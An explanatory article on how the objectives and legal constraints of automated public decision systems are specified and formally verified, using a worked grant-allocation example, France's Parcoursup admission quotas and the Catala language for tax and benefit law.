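# Specifying and verifying the objectives of automated public decision systems

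## What it means to specify and verify an objective

A public decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a public body's decisions about people. Governments use such systems to admit students, pay benefits, rank patients and select people for investigation. Each system serves a goal within legal limits, and usually both are written only as prose, in a statute or a policy paper. A computer can check a program only against an exact statement, so someone first has to translate the prose into one, and much of the difficulty is in that translation.

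### Objectives and constraints

The objective of a system is the quantity or ordering that its builders designed it to optimize, such as the number of patients alive after a year. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A social welfare function combines the well-being of everyone affected by a public decision into one ranking of outcomes. The simplest such rule adds up everyone's benefit, but the scoring of patients for donor organs shows how much the choice of rule matters.

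A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted decision must meet, whatever the gain from breaking it. Together with the objective it gives the general problem:

maximise U(x) over all decisions x that satisfy g(x) ≤ 0

Here x is a decision, U(x) is its score, and g(x) measures how far the decision breaks the rule, with zero or less meaning that it complies. If there are several rules, each has its own function. Engineers and economists have used this form for decades. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write it as a minimisation, which only flips the sign of the objective. Machine learning starts with the same form, as Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. The designer specifies an objective function and a "feasible set" of allowed solutions, and the algorithm searches that set for the best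 one. The alternative is a soft constraint, which subtracts a penalty from the score when a decision breaks the rule. Someone then has to decide how large the penalty should be.

### Two grants, four applicants

Suppose a ministry has two grants to award and four applicants. Its officials put the public benefit of funding each applicant at 9 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C and 3 for D. C and D come from a poorer region, and the law requires at least one of the two grants to go there. A decision is a pair of applicants, U is the sum of their benefits, and g is 1 minus the number of grants that go to the poorer region.

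| Pair | Total benefit U | Grants to the region | g | Lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17 | 0 | 1 | no |
| A and C | 16 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B and C | 15 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| A and D | 12 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B and D | 11 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| C and D | 10 | 2 | −1 | yes |

The ministry would fund A and B without the quota, but with it the best choice is A and C, which gives one unit less benefit. A soft constraint, which only penalizes missing the quota, could fail to produce that choice. With a penalty of 0.5, A and B would still score highest, at 16.5. A penalty of 1.5 would be enough on these figures, but if B's benefit rose to 12, A and B would beat the best lawful pair by 2, which is more than the penalty, and the region would again get nothing.

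Six pairs are easy to check by hand, but a program that handles thousands of applicants, with new figures every year, needs an argument that covers every case. Suppose the program gives the first grant to the highest-scoring applicant from the region and the second to the highest-scoring applicant among everyone left. On the figures above, it picks C, then A.

This method always finds a lawful pair with the highest possible total score. Every lawful pair includes someone from the region. If a pair leaves out the region's top scorer, replacing a regional applicant in the pair with that top scorer cannot lower the total. Either way, the pair now consists of the region's top scorer and one other applicant, who cannot score higher than the best of everyone left. The program chose that best remaining applicant, so no lawful pair has a higher total than the one it chose.

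The argument requires at least one applicant from the region. In a year when nobody there applies, no lawful pair exists, and someone has to decide, without guidance from the proof, whether the ministry withholds a grant or waives the quota.

### Verification against validation

A specification is an exact, usually mathematical, statement of what a system must do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program or model meets its specification. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes how this usually works in Dafny, a programming language built for verification. The programmer writes preconditions, which the inputs must meet, and postconditions, which the output must meet, and an automated solver checks the code against them. For the grants, the precondition is that at least two people apply and at least one comes from the region. The postcondition is that the program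 returns two different applicants, at least one of them from the region, and that no other such pair has a higher total.

Laws tend to fix either a process or a result, a distinction Merigoux (2022) draws in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*. Tax law mostly lays down the steps of a calculation. Anti-discrimination law lets a university choose how to select students and constrains only the outcome. In the grant example, the quota fixes a result, "regional winner first, then the best of the rest" is a process, and the proof above shows that the process delivers the result. Merigoux would like legislators to draft in this way, stating the intended result before the formula, so that someone can prove the formula delivers it.

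Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization* that tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, while proofs check it on all possible inputs. This difference is large in public administration. The French income tax program, for example, takes several thousand input variables, according to Merigoux, and lawyers would have to work out the right answer for each test case by hand, including cases for the combinations of variables that trigger particular provisions.

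A proof about a program of that size is long enough that mistakes can go unnoticed, so programmers run it through a proof assistant, a small program that checks each step. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* that programmers must then trust the proof assistant instead. That trust is better placed, since one stable checker, debugged over decades, can serve every agency's software.

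The proof does not check whether the benefit figures are accurate. Suppose C's true benefit is 4 and D's is 8. The best lawful pair is then A and D, worth 17, but the program still chooses A and C, worth 13, and its proof remains correct. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) sees the same pattern in tax software, the field's clearest success. Illegal outcomes there come mostly from how people translate real events into accounting categories, and seldom from the arithmetic.

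The proof also cannot show that the quota matches the statute. A grant could "go to the region" because the applicant has its registered office there, or because it spends the money there. If A has its headquarters in the capital but will build in the region, the second reading makes A and B lawful after all. Validation checks that the specification says what the law or the public purpose requires. The glossary in *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the engineers' version, in which validation checks whether the team built the right product and verification checks whether it built the product correctly.

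A specification can also go wrong by requiring too little. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The grant specification would have the same weakness without the third part of its postcondition, because B and D, at 11, would pass.

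Experts can miss faults in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but automated checks showed that an empty answer would always satisfy it. *DafnyCert* cites a study of three formally verified distributed systems that found faults in their specifications. These examples involve technical requirements, and there is little reason to expect statutory requirements to be easier to specify correctly.

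Article 6(1) of the EU's Regulation 561/2006 limits a lorry driver's daily driving time to nine hours, or ten hours at most twice a week. Guintchev and colleagues wrote this rule as a two-line function in Gallina, the language of the Rocq proof assistant. The function takes a list of a week's daily driving times and returns "true" if none exceeds ten hours and at most two exceed nine.

The regulation defines "week" as Monday 00:00 to Sunday 24:00, and "daily driving time" as the driving between one rest period and the next. If a driver sets off on Sunday evening and stops on Monday morning, a single daily driving time spans two weeks. If it lasted ten hours and the driver had already used both of the first week's extensions, counting it in the first week makes the driver an offender, but counting it in the second may not. The programmer has to choose which week to count it in, and the code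 can be proved correct with respect to either choice.

Guintchev and colleagues conclude that no mathematical method can settle whether a formal specification matches the intention behind it. Lahiri reaches the same conclusion from software engineering, where the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right. This principle is hard to apply to government, where the legislature wrote the rule, an agency runs the program, a court has final authority over what the rule means, and the person affected by the decision has had no say in the specification.

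### Three kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is proof for every input, as with the grants. It suits systems whose requirements concern the program's own output, but it can take a lot of work. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical software, reports that a system for advising crews whether a helicopter can land on a moving warship took roughly 150 proofs about its specification and 9,000 about its code.

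Many public systems learn their rules from past cases, and then the important facts, such as how often the rule wrongly flags an honest claimant, depend on the population as well as the code. Here the best available guarantee is often a probability bound from data. Thomas and colleagues write it as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the rule it produces, g measures undesirable behaviour and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With δ at 0.05, if officials could draw fresh data and rerun the algorithm many times, at least 95 per cent of the runs would give an acceptable rule. The officials have only one run, and the bound cannot tell them whether theirs is among the exceptions.

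A weaker version controls only the average. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) maximises expected reward while keeping expected loss below a tolerance that the user sets. An average harm of 5 per cent can mean that nine runs in ten harm nobody and the tenth harms half of all cases. The high-probability bound would exclude that pattern if it limited harm to 5 per cent with δ at 0.05.

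Bounds of this sort usually assume that future cases resemble past ones, or differ from them in a way the method can correct for. When future cases do not resemble past ones, this is called distribution shift. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record stops being good evidence if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. More cautious statistics do not necessarily help. In the experiments of *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), one established method stayed well within its risk limit under ordinary conditions, but its guarantee no longer applied once the decision policy changed, as the policies of public agencies often do.

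The remaining kind is a bound relative to a model of the world. Suppose the ministry wants assurance that its grants will not push unemployment in any region above 8 per cent. Inspecting the code could not settle this, because the answer depends on how firms and workers react. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to write a mathematical model of those reactions, state the safety requirement in the model's terms, and have a verifier prove that the system meets the requirement within the model. They ask that the model cover every relevant future effect and err on the pessimistic side where feasible. The proof's value outside the model depends on how well the model meets those conditions.

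A provable bound is a limit on how often or how badly a system can fail, proved under stated assumptions. Probability bounds and model-based bounds are both provable bounds.

### Rules, discretion and open texture

The function g must return an answer for every case, but legal language often does not determine one. An official has discretion when the law leaves a choice, rather than settling the outcome once the facts are known. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why even rules that look plain leave some discretion. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car, and inspecting the object will not settle the question.

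Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that logical deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra, and that somebody must take responsibility for deciding them. Open texture is the room for judgement that general words leave in cases their authors did not foresee.

Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagines citizens who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. He also imagines a ban on sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. Another arrives with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the ban makes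 the first man guilty and the second not, which seems backwards.

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) counts the exchange between Hart and Fuller among the landmarks of modern jurisprudence. On Hart's account, an agency could automate the clear cases at a rule's core and send the borderline cases in its penumbra to a human official. But if Fuller is right, even recognising a core case requires understanding the rule's purpose, so a program that separates easy cases from hard ones will sometimes sort them wrongly without any sign of error.

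Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, broadly agree with Hart. For deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules, they think software can prove that the result follows from the formalised rule. For questions such as whether a sanction is proportionate, they think it can check only the structure of the argument, which means checking that every required factor appears and that each step follows from the last.

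They add, drawing on the philosopher John Horty, that precedent narrows the range of doubtful cases. Once a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast and dangerous, despite its recreational use, a motor scooter that presents the same danger must also count as a vehicle. An ambulance introduces a reason that no earlier court has weighed, so the next court is free to decide either way. Hart noted that human invention keeps producing such cases, so precedent may never settle them all.

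Legislators also leave words open on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that terms like "reasonable" and "fair" delegate discretion to the courts. Anyone who replaces such a word with a number makes a decision that the legislature had assigned to someone else. This can be done responsibly. German law, for example, requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance", a phrase that does not by itself yield a figure. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how Maierhofer and colleagues made it computable by drawing on legal experts, court rulings and the German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 kilometres an hour.

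### The case for formalising, and the case against

Consistency is the most obvious gain. A single published specification gives every agency the same reading of Article 6(1) and every identical case the same answer. Without one, two programmers can read the article differently, so that their systems fine different drivers. Publication also opens the rule to scrutiny. French researchers have written tax and benefit statutes as programs in a language called Catala, and Merigoux hopes that such programs will let legislators see what a reform does before they vote. But Guintchev and colleagues caution that most citizens, and most of the civil servants who apply the law, cannot read a formal language.

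The better-documented benefit of formalising is that it exposes errors early. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* reports that before NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis of its control software found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed. Merigoux gives an example from social benefits, in which a programmer assumes that each child belongs to one household and a lawyer working alongside asks about parents who share custody.

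But automating a decision also removes judgement from it. In an ordinary dispute, a citizen can argue for a different reading of the law until a judge decides. Merigoux observes that a program contains only its designer's reading, which is why a right of appeal to a human matters so much. The problem arises even when rules seem precise. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of automated umpiring, notes that legal scholars in the 2000s already doubted whether enforcing rules perfectly to the letter was desirable.

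The other worry is false precision. In the grant example, A beats B 9 to 8. If the officials' estimates could be off by two points either way, those scores give little reason to prefer A. The program will still fund A and reject B every time, with a valid proof that no lawful choice scores higher.

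## Parcoursup and the proved admission quotas

Parcoursup is the national platform through which school leavers in France apply for the first year of higher education. The French higher education ministry reports that by 11 July 2026, 660,399 school pupils had applied in that year's round and 576,749 had received at least one offer (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, 2026). The law requires the platform to favour pupils on need-based scholarships and, for some programmes, pupils who live in the region. Computer scientists expressed both requirements mathematically and proved that an algorithm meets them.

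### From applications to offers

Parcoursup replaced Admission Post-Bac in 2018. The older system asked applicants to rank their choices. Gleyo (2025) recounts in *Quotas for scholarship recipients* that it ran short of places in bachelor's degrees that were supposed to take everyone. In 2017, 92 of those degrees drew lots among priority applicants. Parcoursup abolished the lotteries and had oversubscribed degrees rank their applicants instead. It also stopped asking applicants to rank their choices at the start.

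A committee at each programme reads the applications and produces an academic ranking. The platform then moves some candidates up to satisfy the legal quotas, and the resulting "call order" is the order in which candidates receive offers. In 2026 the committees submitted their rankings on 20 May and the first offers went out on 2 June (Parcoursup, 2026). Each day the platform makes new offers to fill places freed by refusals. A pupil can accept one offer and keep waiting for a better one, although Parcoursup (2026) now tells pupils to rank the applications they are still waiting on.

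### From the statute to a formula

Under the statute, the regional education authority sets a minimum percentage of scholarship holders among the school leavers "retenus" (selected). Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist at the French research agency CNRS, worked on the algorithm with her colleague Hugo Gimbert. In *Algorithmes et transformation des processus des administrations*, she first translates the statutory sentence as "at least 25 per cent scholarship holders in programme f", which she calls ambiguous.

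"Selected" could mean the pupils who receive an offer or the pupils who end up enrolling. A percentage also has to be calculated from a total, but nobody knows in advance how many offers a programme will make, because every refusal leads to another offer. The literal version doesn't specify what to do when too few scholarship holders want to join a programme.

The version used in the platform deals with all three problems. For any number k of offers a programme makes, either at least k/4 go to scholarship holders or every scholarship holder on its list has already had an offer. Mathieu notes that this guarantees an opportunity, not an outcome. Candidates can decline offers, so, as Gleyo points out, a programme can comply fully and enrol no scholarship holders.

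Another option was to reserve a quarter of the places and adjust the offers as replies came in. In Mathieu's comparison, this gives more control over who finally enrols, but pupils can no longer tell much from their position on the waiting list. Reordering the list once, before any offers go out, is simpler to explain and works with any method of making offers. These are sensible reasons, but they concern policy and design. The word "retenus" could refer to pupils who receive an offer or pupils who take up a place, so the choice of method determines which of the two the state promises poorer pupils.

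For non-selective programmes with more applicants than places, the authority also sets a second quota, which caps the share of pupils from outside the local education region. Mathieu gives the example of a programme that may take at most 4 per cent from outside and must take at least 25 per cent scholarship holders. At least 21 per cent of its offers then have to go to scholarship holders from the region. If the region has too few of them and many others apply from elsewhere, no list satisfies both quotas. An amendment to the law settled the conflict by giving priority to the scholarship quota, a choice a programmer could otherwise have made quietly. Mathieu concludes that the law should determine the code and not the reverse, but that the people responsible for each have to talk to each other.

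The amendment left some choices open. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Document de présentation des algorithmes de Parcoursup* (2021), which sets out the specification, treats the cap on outsiders as a minimum share of residents. One of its examples has 100 places, a resident quota of 95 per cent and a scholarship quota of 10 per cent. By place 50 the algorithm has called all five resident scholarship holders. It then has to call scholarship holders from elsewhere at places 51, 61, 71, 81 and 91. Two other outsiders are already among the first 50, so residents get only 93 of the 100 offers.

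Yet 100 offers could have met both quotas exactly, with five scholarship holders from the region, five scholarship holders from outside it and 90 other residents. The algorithm does not find this combination because it fills one place at a time and does not hold outsiders back early on to leave room for others later. The ministry says the priority rule applies when it is impossible to satisfy both quotas at once. This case counts as impossible only if one considers each place in turn rather than all 100 together.

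### Running the algorithm

The algorithm fills the call order from the top. With only the scholarship quota in force, it counts the number b of scholarship holders already placed when it reaches place k, and compares b/k with the quota. If b/k is below the quota, the quota is binding, and place k goes to the best-ranked scholarship holder still waiting, if there is one. Otherwise it goes to the best-ranked candidate still waiting.

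*Vérification de l'algorithme de calcul des ordres d'appel dans Parcoursup* (Castéran, Gimbert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with eleven candidates and a 20 per cent quota. The programme ranks them C1, C2, B3, C4, C5, C6, C7, C8, C9, B10, C11, and only B3 and B10 hold scholarships.

| Place k | Scholarship holders already placed, b | b/k | Quota binding? | Candidate called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
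| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | yes | B3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | no | C1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | no | C2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | no | C4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | no | C5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | yes | B10 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.29 | no | C6 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | no | C7 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.22 | no | C8 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | no | C9 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.18 | yes, but none left | C11 |

B3 climbs two places and B10 climbs four. Six other candidates each drop by one, and C4, C5 and C11 stay where they were. If the programme had only two seats and nobody declined, C2 would lose an offer to B3.

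The specification rounds quotas up, so even 5 per cent of one place becomes one place, and any quota above zero puts a scholarship holder first. In a programme with three places, a 5 per cent quota means that at least one offer in three goes to a scholarship holder. An earlier edition of the specification (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, 2019) allowed exceptions for very small programmes and for private programmes that had not signed up to the quotas.

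### Three properties

The specification is a list of properties that the call order must have. Here d₁, d₂, …, dₙ is the call order of the n candidates a programme has ranked, q is the scholarship quota as a fraction, and B(k) is the number of scholarship holders among the first k. Castéran and colleagues label three of the properties Q1, Q3 and P4.

Q1 is the quota itself:

for every k from 1 to n: B(k) ≥ ⌈q·k⌉, or none of dₖ₊₁, …, dₙ holds a scholarship

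The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Q1 covers only candidates whom the programme has ranked, and selective programmes may leave applicants unranked, which amounts to a refusal. A selective programme that ranked no scholarship holders would therefore satisfy Q1 automatically. Gleyo considers this kind of evasion impractical because the committees cannot see who holds a scholarship, but the proof does not cover the committees' access to data.

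Q3 protects individuals. If a scholarship holder who lives in the region has rank r in the academic ranking, nobody overtakes that candidate:

position in the call order ≤ r

The other groups have weaker protection. In a programme with only a scholarship quota, the ministry's specification limits how far a candidate without a scholarship can fall in the ranking. With a 20 per cent quota, a candidate ranked 100th can fall no lower than 126th.

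P4 says that the algorithm disturbs the programme's own ranking as little as the quota allows. An inversion is a pair of candidates whom the call order puts the opposite way round from the academic ranking. Writing Inv(d) for the number of inversions in an order d:

if the resident quota is zero, Inv(d) ≤ Inv(d′) for every order d′ that satisfies Q1

The objective is to keep inversions low, and Q1 is the hard constraint. The example with eleven candidates has six inversions, two from moving B3 up and four from moving B10 up, and no lawful order has fewer.

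The proof works by swapping candidates. Swapping an inverted pair back always reduces the number of inversions, and this is the key lemma. Now take any rival order that meets the quota. If it contains an inversion other than a scholarship holder ahead of a better-ranked candidate without one, swapping that pair reduces the count and leaves the quota intact. After enough swaps, only scholarship holders have overtaken anyone. LaBRI's *Parcoursup / Calcul de l'ordre d'appel des candidats*, the proof published by the Bordeaux computer science laboratory where Gimbert works, then looks at the first place where the rival and the algorithm differ, and there are three cases:

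- Both orders call the same type of candidate. This cannot happen, since each would have taken the better-ranked one.
- The algorithm calls a scholarship holder and the rival does not. The algorithm does this out of turn only when the quota is binding, so the rival breaks the quota.
- The rival calls a scholarship holder and the algorithm does not. The rival has promoted someone earlier than necessary, and another swap would improve it.

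P4 still depends on a judgement about what counts as a small disturbance. Counting inversions gives the same weight to a swap between the first and second candidates as to one between the 199th and 200th, though only one of those swaps may affect who gets in. The ministry's specification offers some reassurance by listing a further property, that the same call order is also the best lawful one under a quite different criterion, in which the first place matters most, then the second, and so on.

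P4 does not extend to programmes with both quotas. For these, the specification sets minimum shares and limits how far each type of candidate can fall, but it includes no claim that the result is the best possible. In the example with 93 residents, it guarantees only 89 among the first 100 offers, so the algorithm exceeds this guarantee.

### The proof and the program that runs

A team at a computer science laboratory near Paris began the work with money from the ministry, proving some properties of a version with one quota. Castéran and colleagues completed that proof, then did the proof for the version with two quotas, the one in use. They wrote it in WhyML, the language of the verification tool Why3, which, much like Dafny, uses automatic provers for the checking.

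The project has a little over 8,000 lines, including about 400 for the algorithm and its annotations. The lemma about swaps looked too hard for Why3 at first, so they proved it in about 1,300 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. They later proved it in Why3 as well. The Coq proof gives more confidence because it does not rely on outside provers.

But the platform ran a Java program, not the WhyML one, and Castéran and colleagues state that their proof rules out bugs only in the WhyML version. That version follows the Java almost line by line, which makes a serious difference between them less likely, but the translation could still contain errors. An earlier attempt to verify the Java code directly remained unfinished in 2022.

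The ministry relied on two other safeguards for the Java code. The program used run-time verification, checking its own output against the specification and raising an error if a property failed. Staff also compared its results with those of a second implementation written in PL/SQL, a database language.

A run-time check is weaker than a proof because it covers only the runs that have already happened, and next year's data could still cause a failure. The difference matters less for Parcoursup because the platform computes each call order once a year, before any offers go out. In 2026, there were nearly two weeks between the rankings and the first offers. An error found in that window would be a nuisance, but nobody would have lost a place yet. The checks were also ready in the first year, long before the proofs. Mathieu considers them useful even where a proof exists, since they protect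 the property when someone later changes the code.

A program can check Q1 by going down the finished list and counting, but it cannot check P4 by comparing the list with every alternative, since even eleven candidates can be ordered in 39,916,800 ways. If two separate implementations agree, that is some evidence that the order is right, but two programmers can make the same mistake.

Since 2022 the researchers have also worked on narrowing the gap by generating Java from the verified WhyML. Why3's *Compilation of WhyML modules into Java classes*, from the manual for a recent version of the tool, describes how to do this. In proof pages that LaBRI last rebuilt in December 2025, the run-time check for the quota is a WhyML program marked for translation into Java. Under its contract, the check passes only if the list satisfies the quota and raises an error only if the list breaks it. It avoids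 rounding problems by comparing two whole numbers, 100 times the number of scholarship holders and the quota percentage times the number of candidates.

This gets most of the benefit with less work. If the checker is trustworthy, a bug in the main program can stop a run but cannot cause an unlawful list to pass the check. Some trust is still necessary. Why3's manual warns that translation removes the contracts, so if handwritten Java passes invalid data to the generated code, the mistake goes undetected unless a programmer has added an explicit test. It is also unclear whether the ministry runs the generated Java in production. LaBRI's *Parcoursup* page calls the WhyML code a "reference implementation", which is a weaker claim.

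The proof is also limited to the call order. Another algorithm decides each day which offers to send, and in 2022 it had run-time checks but no formal proof. The hardest part is allocating boarding places. A candidate may rank high for the programme but low for the boarding house, whose ranking depends on family income and distance from home, and several programmes may share one boarding house. Mathieu reports a theorem that the daily cut-offs are well defined, but Castéran and colleagues had not yet checked the corresponding result with a proof tool.

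Ideally, among the pupils who finally enrol, those with a boarding place would rank higher on the boarding list than those who asked for one and did not get it. No proof can establish this property, because guaranteeing it would require knowing in advance who will eventually receive an offer, as the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur explains. The algorithm instead estimates this from how far down the list each programme has got so far, and holds some places back.

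### The rankings that go in

All of these guarantees start from the academic ranking, and P4 makes the result depend on it as much as the law permits. If a committee gave extra credit to pupils from a famous school, the algorithm would preserve that advantage except where the quota forced a change.

The committees have wide freedom. A fact-finding mission of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found that they usually handle hundreds or thousands of files by using their own "local algorithms" to pre-select candidates. The national algorithms are public, but the mission found the local ones opaque and said they often went beyond the criteria displayed on the platform. By comparison, it said the quotas changed the lists only marginally.

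Parcoursup's own ethics committee had reached a similar view earlier. Falque-Pierrotin, Berry and colleagues (2021) reported to parliament in *Parcoursup à la croisée des chemins* that most programmes pre-ranked candidates by numerical criteria, and that candidates did not always know this or the exact scales. They recommended publishing the scales and the weight of qualitative criteria, voluntarily at first.

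The secrecy has been disputed in court. After a decision by the Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, in April 2020, the committees began to publish reports on how they had examined applications. The reports appear after applications have been examined, so they help next year's applicants more than this year's. AEFE (2026), the agency for French schools abroad, says that the reports contain more data from 2026. According to Parcoursup, a pupil rejected by a selective programme can also ask for the reasons.

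In a separate case, the association Ouvre-boîte asked for all of the platform's code. The official commission on access to documents supported the request, except for the parts that protect security. The ministry refused, and told the Paris administrative court that the code contained many vulnerabilities that would take years to fix. The court rejected the request because publication would expose them. Latombe, a member of parliament, raised the issue with the government in February 2024 in *Vulnérabilités et manque de transparence de Parcoursup*. The ministry answered that everything affecting admission decisions was already public, and that the rest handled security and connections to other systems. Outsiders can therefore read the quota algorithm, but they have to trust the ministry that none of the unpublished code affects admissions.

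### What the quotas changed

Gleyo's study provides the best evidence so far on whether the quotas help poorer pupils. It covers 2014 to 2017 on the old platform and 2018 to 2020 on Parcoursup. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which measures how results changed for scholarship holders after 2018 and subtracts the change for similar pupils without scholarships. Gleyo measures each programme's prestige by the average school-leaving marks of the students it admits.

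In the general academic track, scholarship holders entered slightly more prestigious programmes, with a gain of 0.05 standard deviations in 2018 that grew to 0.10 by 2020. In the vocational track, admissions to two-year technical courses rose by about two percentage points in 2018 and 2019, but admissions to bachelor's degrees fell by as much. Gleyo found no robust and lasting effect on whether scholarship holders entered higher education at all, where they applied, or their marks at school. Each programme's quota was published from 2020, but this did not change where they applied.

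One reason for the small effect is how the authorities set the quotas. In 2018 they had discretion, and in about half of programmes with at least 20 places they chose a figure below the share of scholarship holders among applicants. Since 2019 there has been a formula:

quota = the larger of 5 per cent and (share of scholarship holders among applicants + 2 percentage points)

An elite preparatory course where 6 per cent of applicants hold scholarships therefore gets a quota of 8 per cent, and a technical course where 40 per cent do gets a quota of 42 per cent. The formula keeps scholarship holders' share of offers from falling below their share of applications, but it sets the lowest quotas for the programmes where they make up the smallest share of applicants. Gleyo cites research showing that scholarship holders apply less ambitiously than others with the same marks, and a quota based on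 applications reproduces that difference in the offers.

The ethics committee was more enthusiastic. Falque-Pierrotin and colleagues credited the quotas with encouraging scholarship holders to apply and raising their share of admitted school pupils from 20 to 25 per cent. Gleyo argues that the methods behind the official reports cannot show cause and effect. The number of scholarship holders was growing every year, which would have raised their share of admissions even without quotas.

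Gleyo's estimates have weaknesses too. The growth in scholarship holders may have changed the makeup of that group, and many vocational pupils never register on the platform. The quotas were also introduced in the same year as the rest of Parcoursup. If the end of the lotteries or the new committees affected scholarship holders differently from similar pupils, that difference would appear in the estimates as an effect of the quotas. Still, a separate comparison of matched pupils gives a result in the same direction. Before the quotas, scholarship holders were slightly lower on waiting lists than similar pupils without scholarships, and afterwards their chances of admission improved substantially relative to those pupils.

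The scholarship is itself a proxy for need. Until 2024 families had to apply for it, and official statements acknowledged that many eligible families did not. The algorithm treated pupils from those families like any others without a scholarship, and could move scholarship holders from equally poor homes ahead of them.

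## French taxes and benefits written in Catala

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states logical rules and the computer derives their consequences. Given the facts about a person, the program could determine whether they qualified for British nationality. The team had difficulty with the rule that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom is presumed to have a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Under this rule, a later fact can overturn a conclusion that was right at the time, but in classical logic a new fact never removes an old conclusion. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, report that the 1986 team acknowledged this limitation, and that the large organisations that maintain legal software never widely adopted logic programming.

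Merigoux and his colleagues designed Catala to handle such rules directly. The language comes from Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, and is meant for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes, family benefits and pensions. Supporters of writing such laws as programs call the practice "rules as code". Mistakes in these programs can be very expensive. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) cites Phoenix, the payroll system for Canadian civil servants, which caused pay problems for more than half of them. It was meant to save 70 million dollars a year but led to 2.2 billion in unplanned spending.

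### Statute and code side by side

A Catala programmer copies a paragraph of the law into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath, so a reader can compare the two.

French income tax shows why this helps. The tax administration, the DGFiP, calculates it with a system from 1990 that has about 80,000 lines of code in M, the administration's own language. A French paper also titled *Catala* (2022) prints an expression from the published M code and says that only the person who wrote it could know which article of law it represents.

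This is also a legal problem, because French law lets people ask how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them, and an agency can hardly explain a decision if its own staff cannot connect the code to the law. When a Catala program runs, it can log each rule it used and where that rule appears in the statute. Merigoux and colleagues think this log could be developed into an explanation for citizens. It would help someone who wants to know which rule set their benefit, but it would help less with a dispute over how the agency interprets the rule, because the log records the interpretation without justifying it.

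Catala also changes how lawyers and programmers divide the work. In French agencies, lawyers usually write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers code from it, often without going back to the statute. Staff at one large administration told Merigoux and colleagues that programmers spent hours on the phone with lawyers because the specification left questions open. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the legal text together. The designers do not expect lawyers to write the code alone.

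Working this way makes small decisions explicit. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts profit on the sale of a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. To write its first paragraph in Catala, the team had to state that two years means 730 days, which a regulation confirms, and that the years of ownership and the years of residence need not overlap.

### A general rule and its exceptions

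Statutes usually give the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes in a different legal code. Default logic matches this structure, since a general rule holds unless an exception applies. Goutagny and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified income tax. The general rate is 20 per cent. A household with an income of $10,000 or less pays 10 per cent, and a household with three or more children pays 15 per cent. In Catala's underlying notation this becomes, with slight changes for readability:

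rate = ⟨ income ≤ $10,000 : 10%, children ≥ 3 : 15% | always : 20% ⟩

The exceptions are to the left of the bar, and the general rule is to the right with its condition, which here is "always". The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, that exception sets the rate. If none applies and the general rule's condition is true, the general rate applies.

| Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Rate | Tax |
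|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 | none | 20% | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | large family | 15% | $7,500 |
| $8,000 | 1 | low income | 10% | $800 |
| $8,000 | 3 | both | conflict | no result |

For the last household, the program stops and reports the two clashing definitions, as it would even if both exceptions gave the same rate. In most programming languages, a programmer would write the rules as a series of tests, and the order of the tests would determine, without warning, whether this family owed $800 or $1,200. Goutagny and colleagues insist that lawyers should make that choice. If precedent favoured the taxpayer, for example, the programmer would rank the low-income exception above the other.

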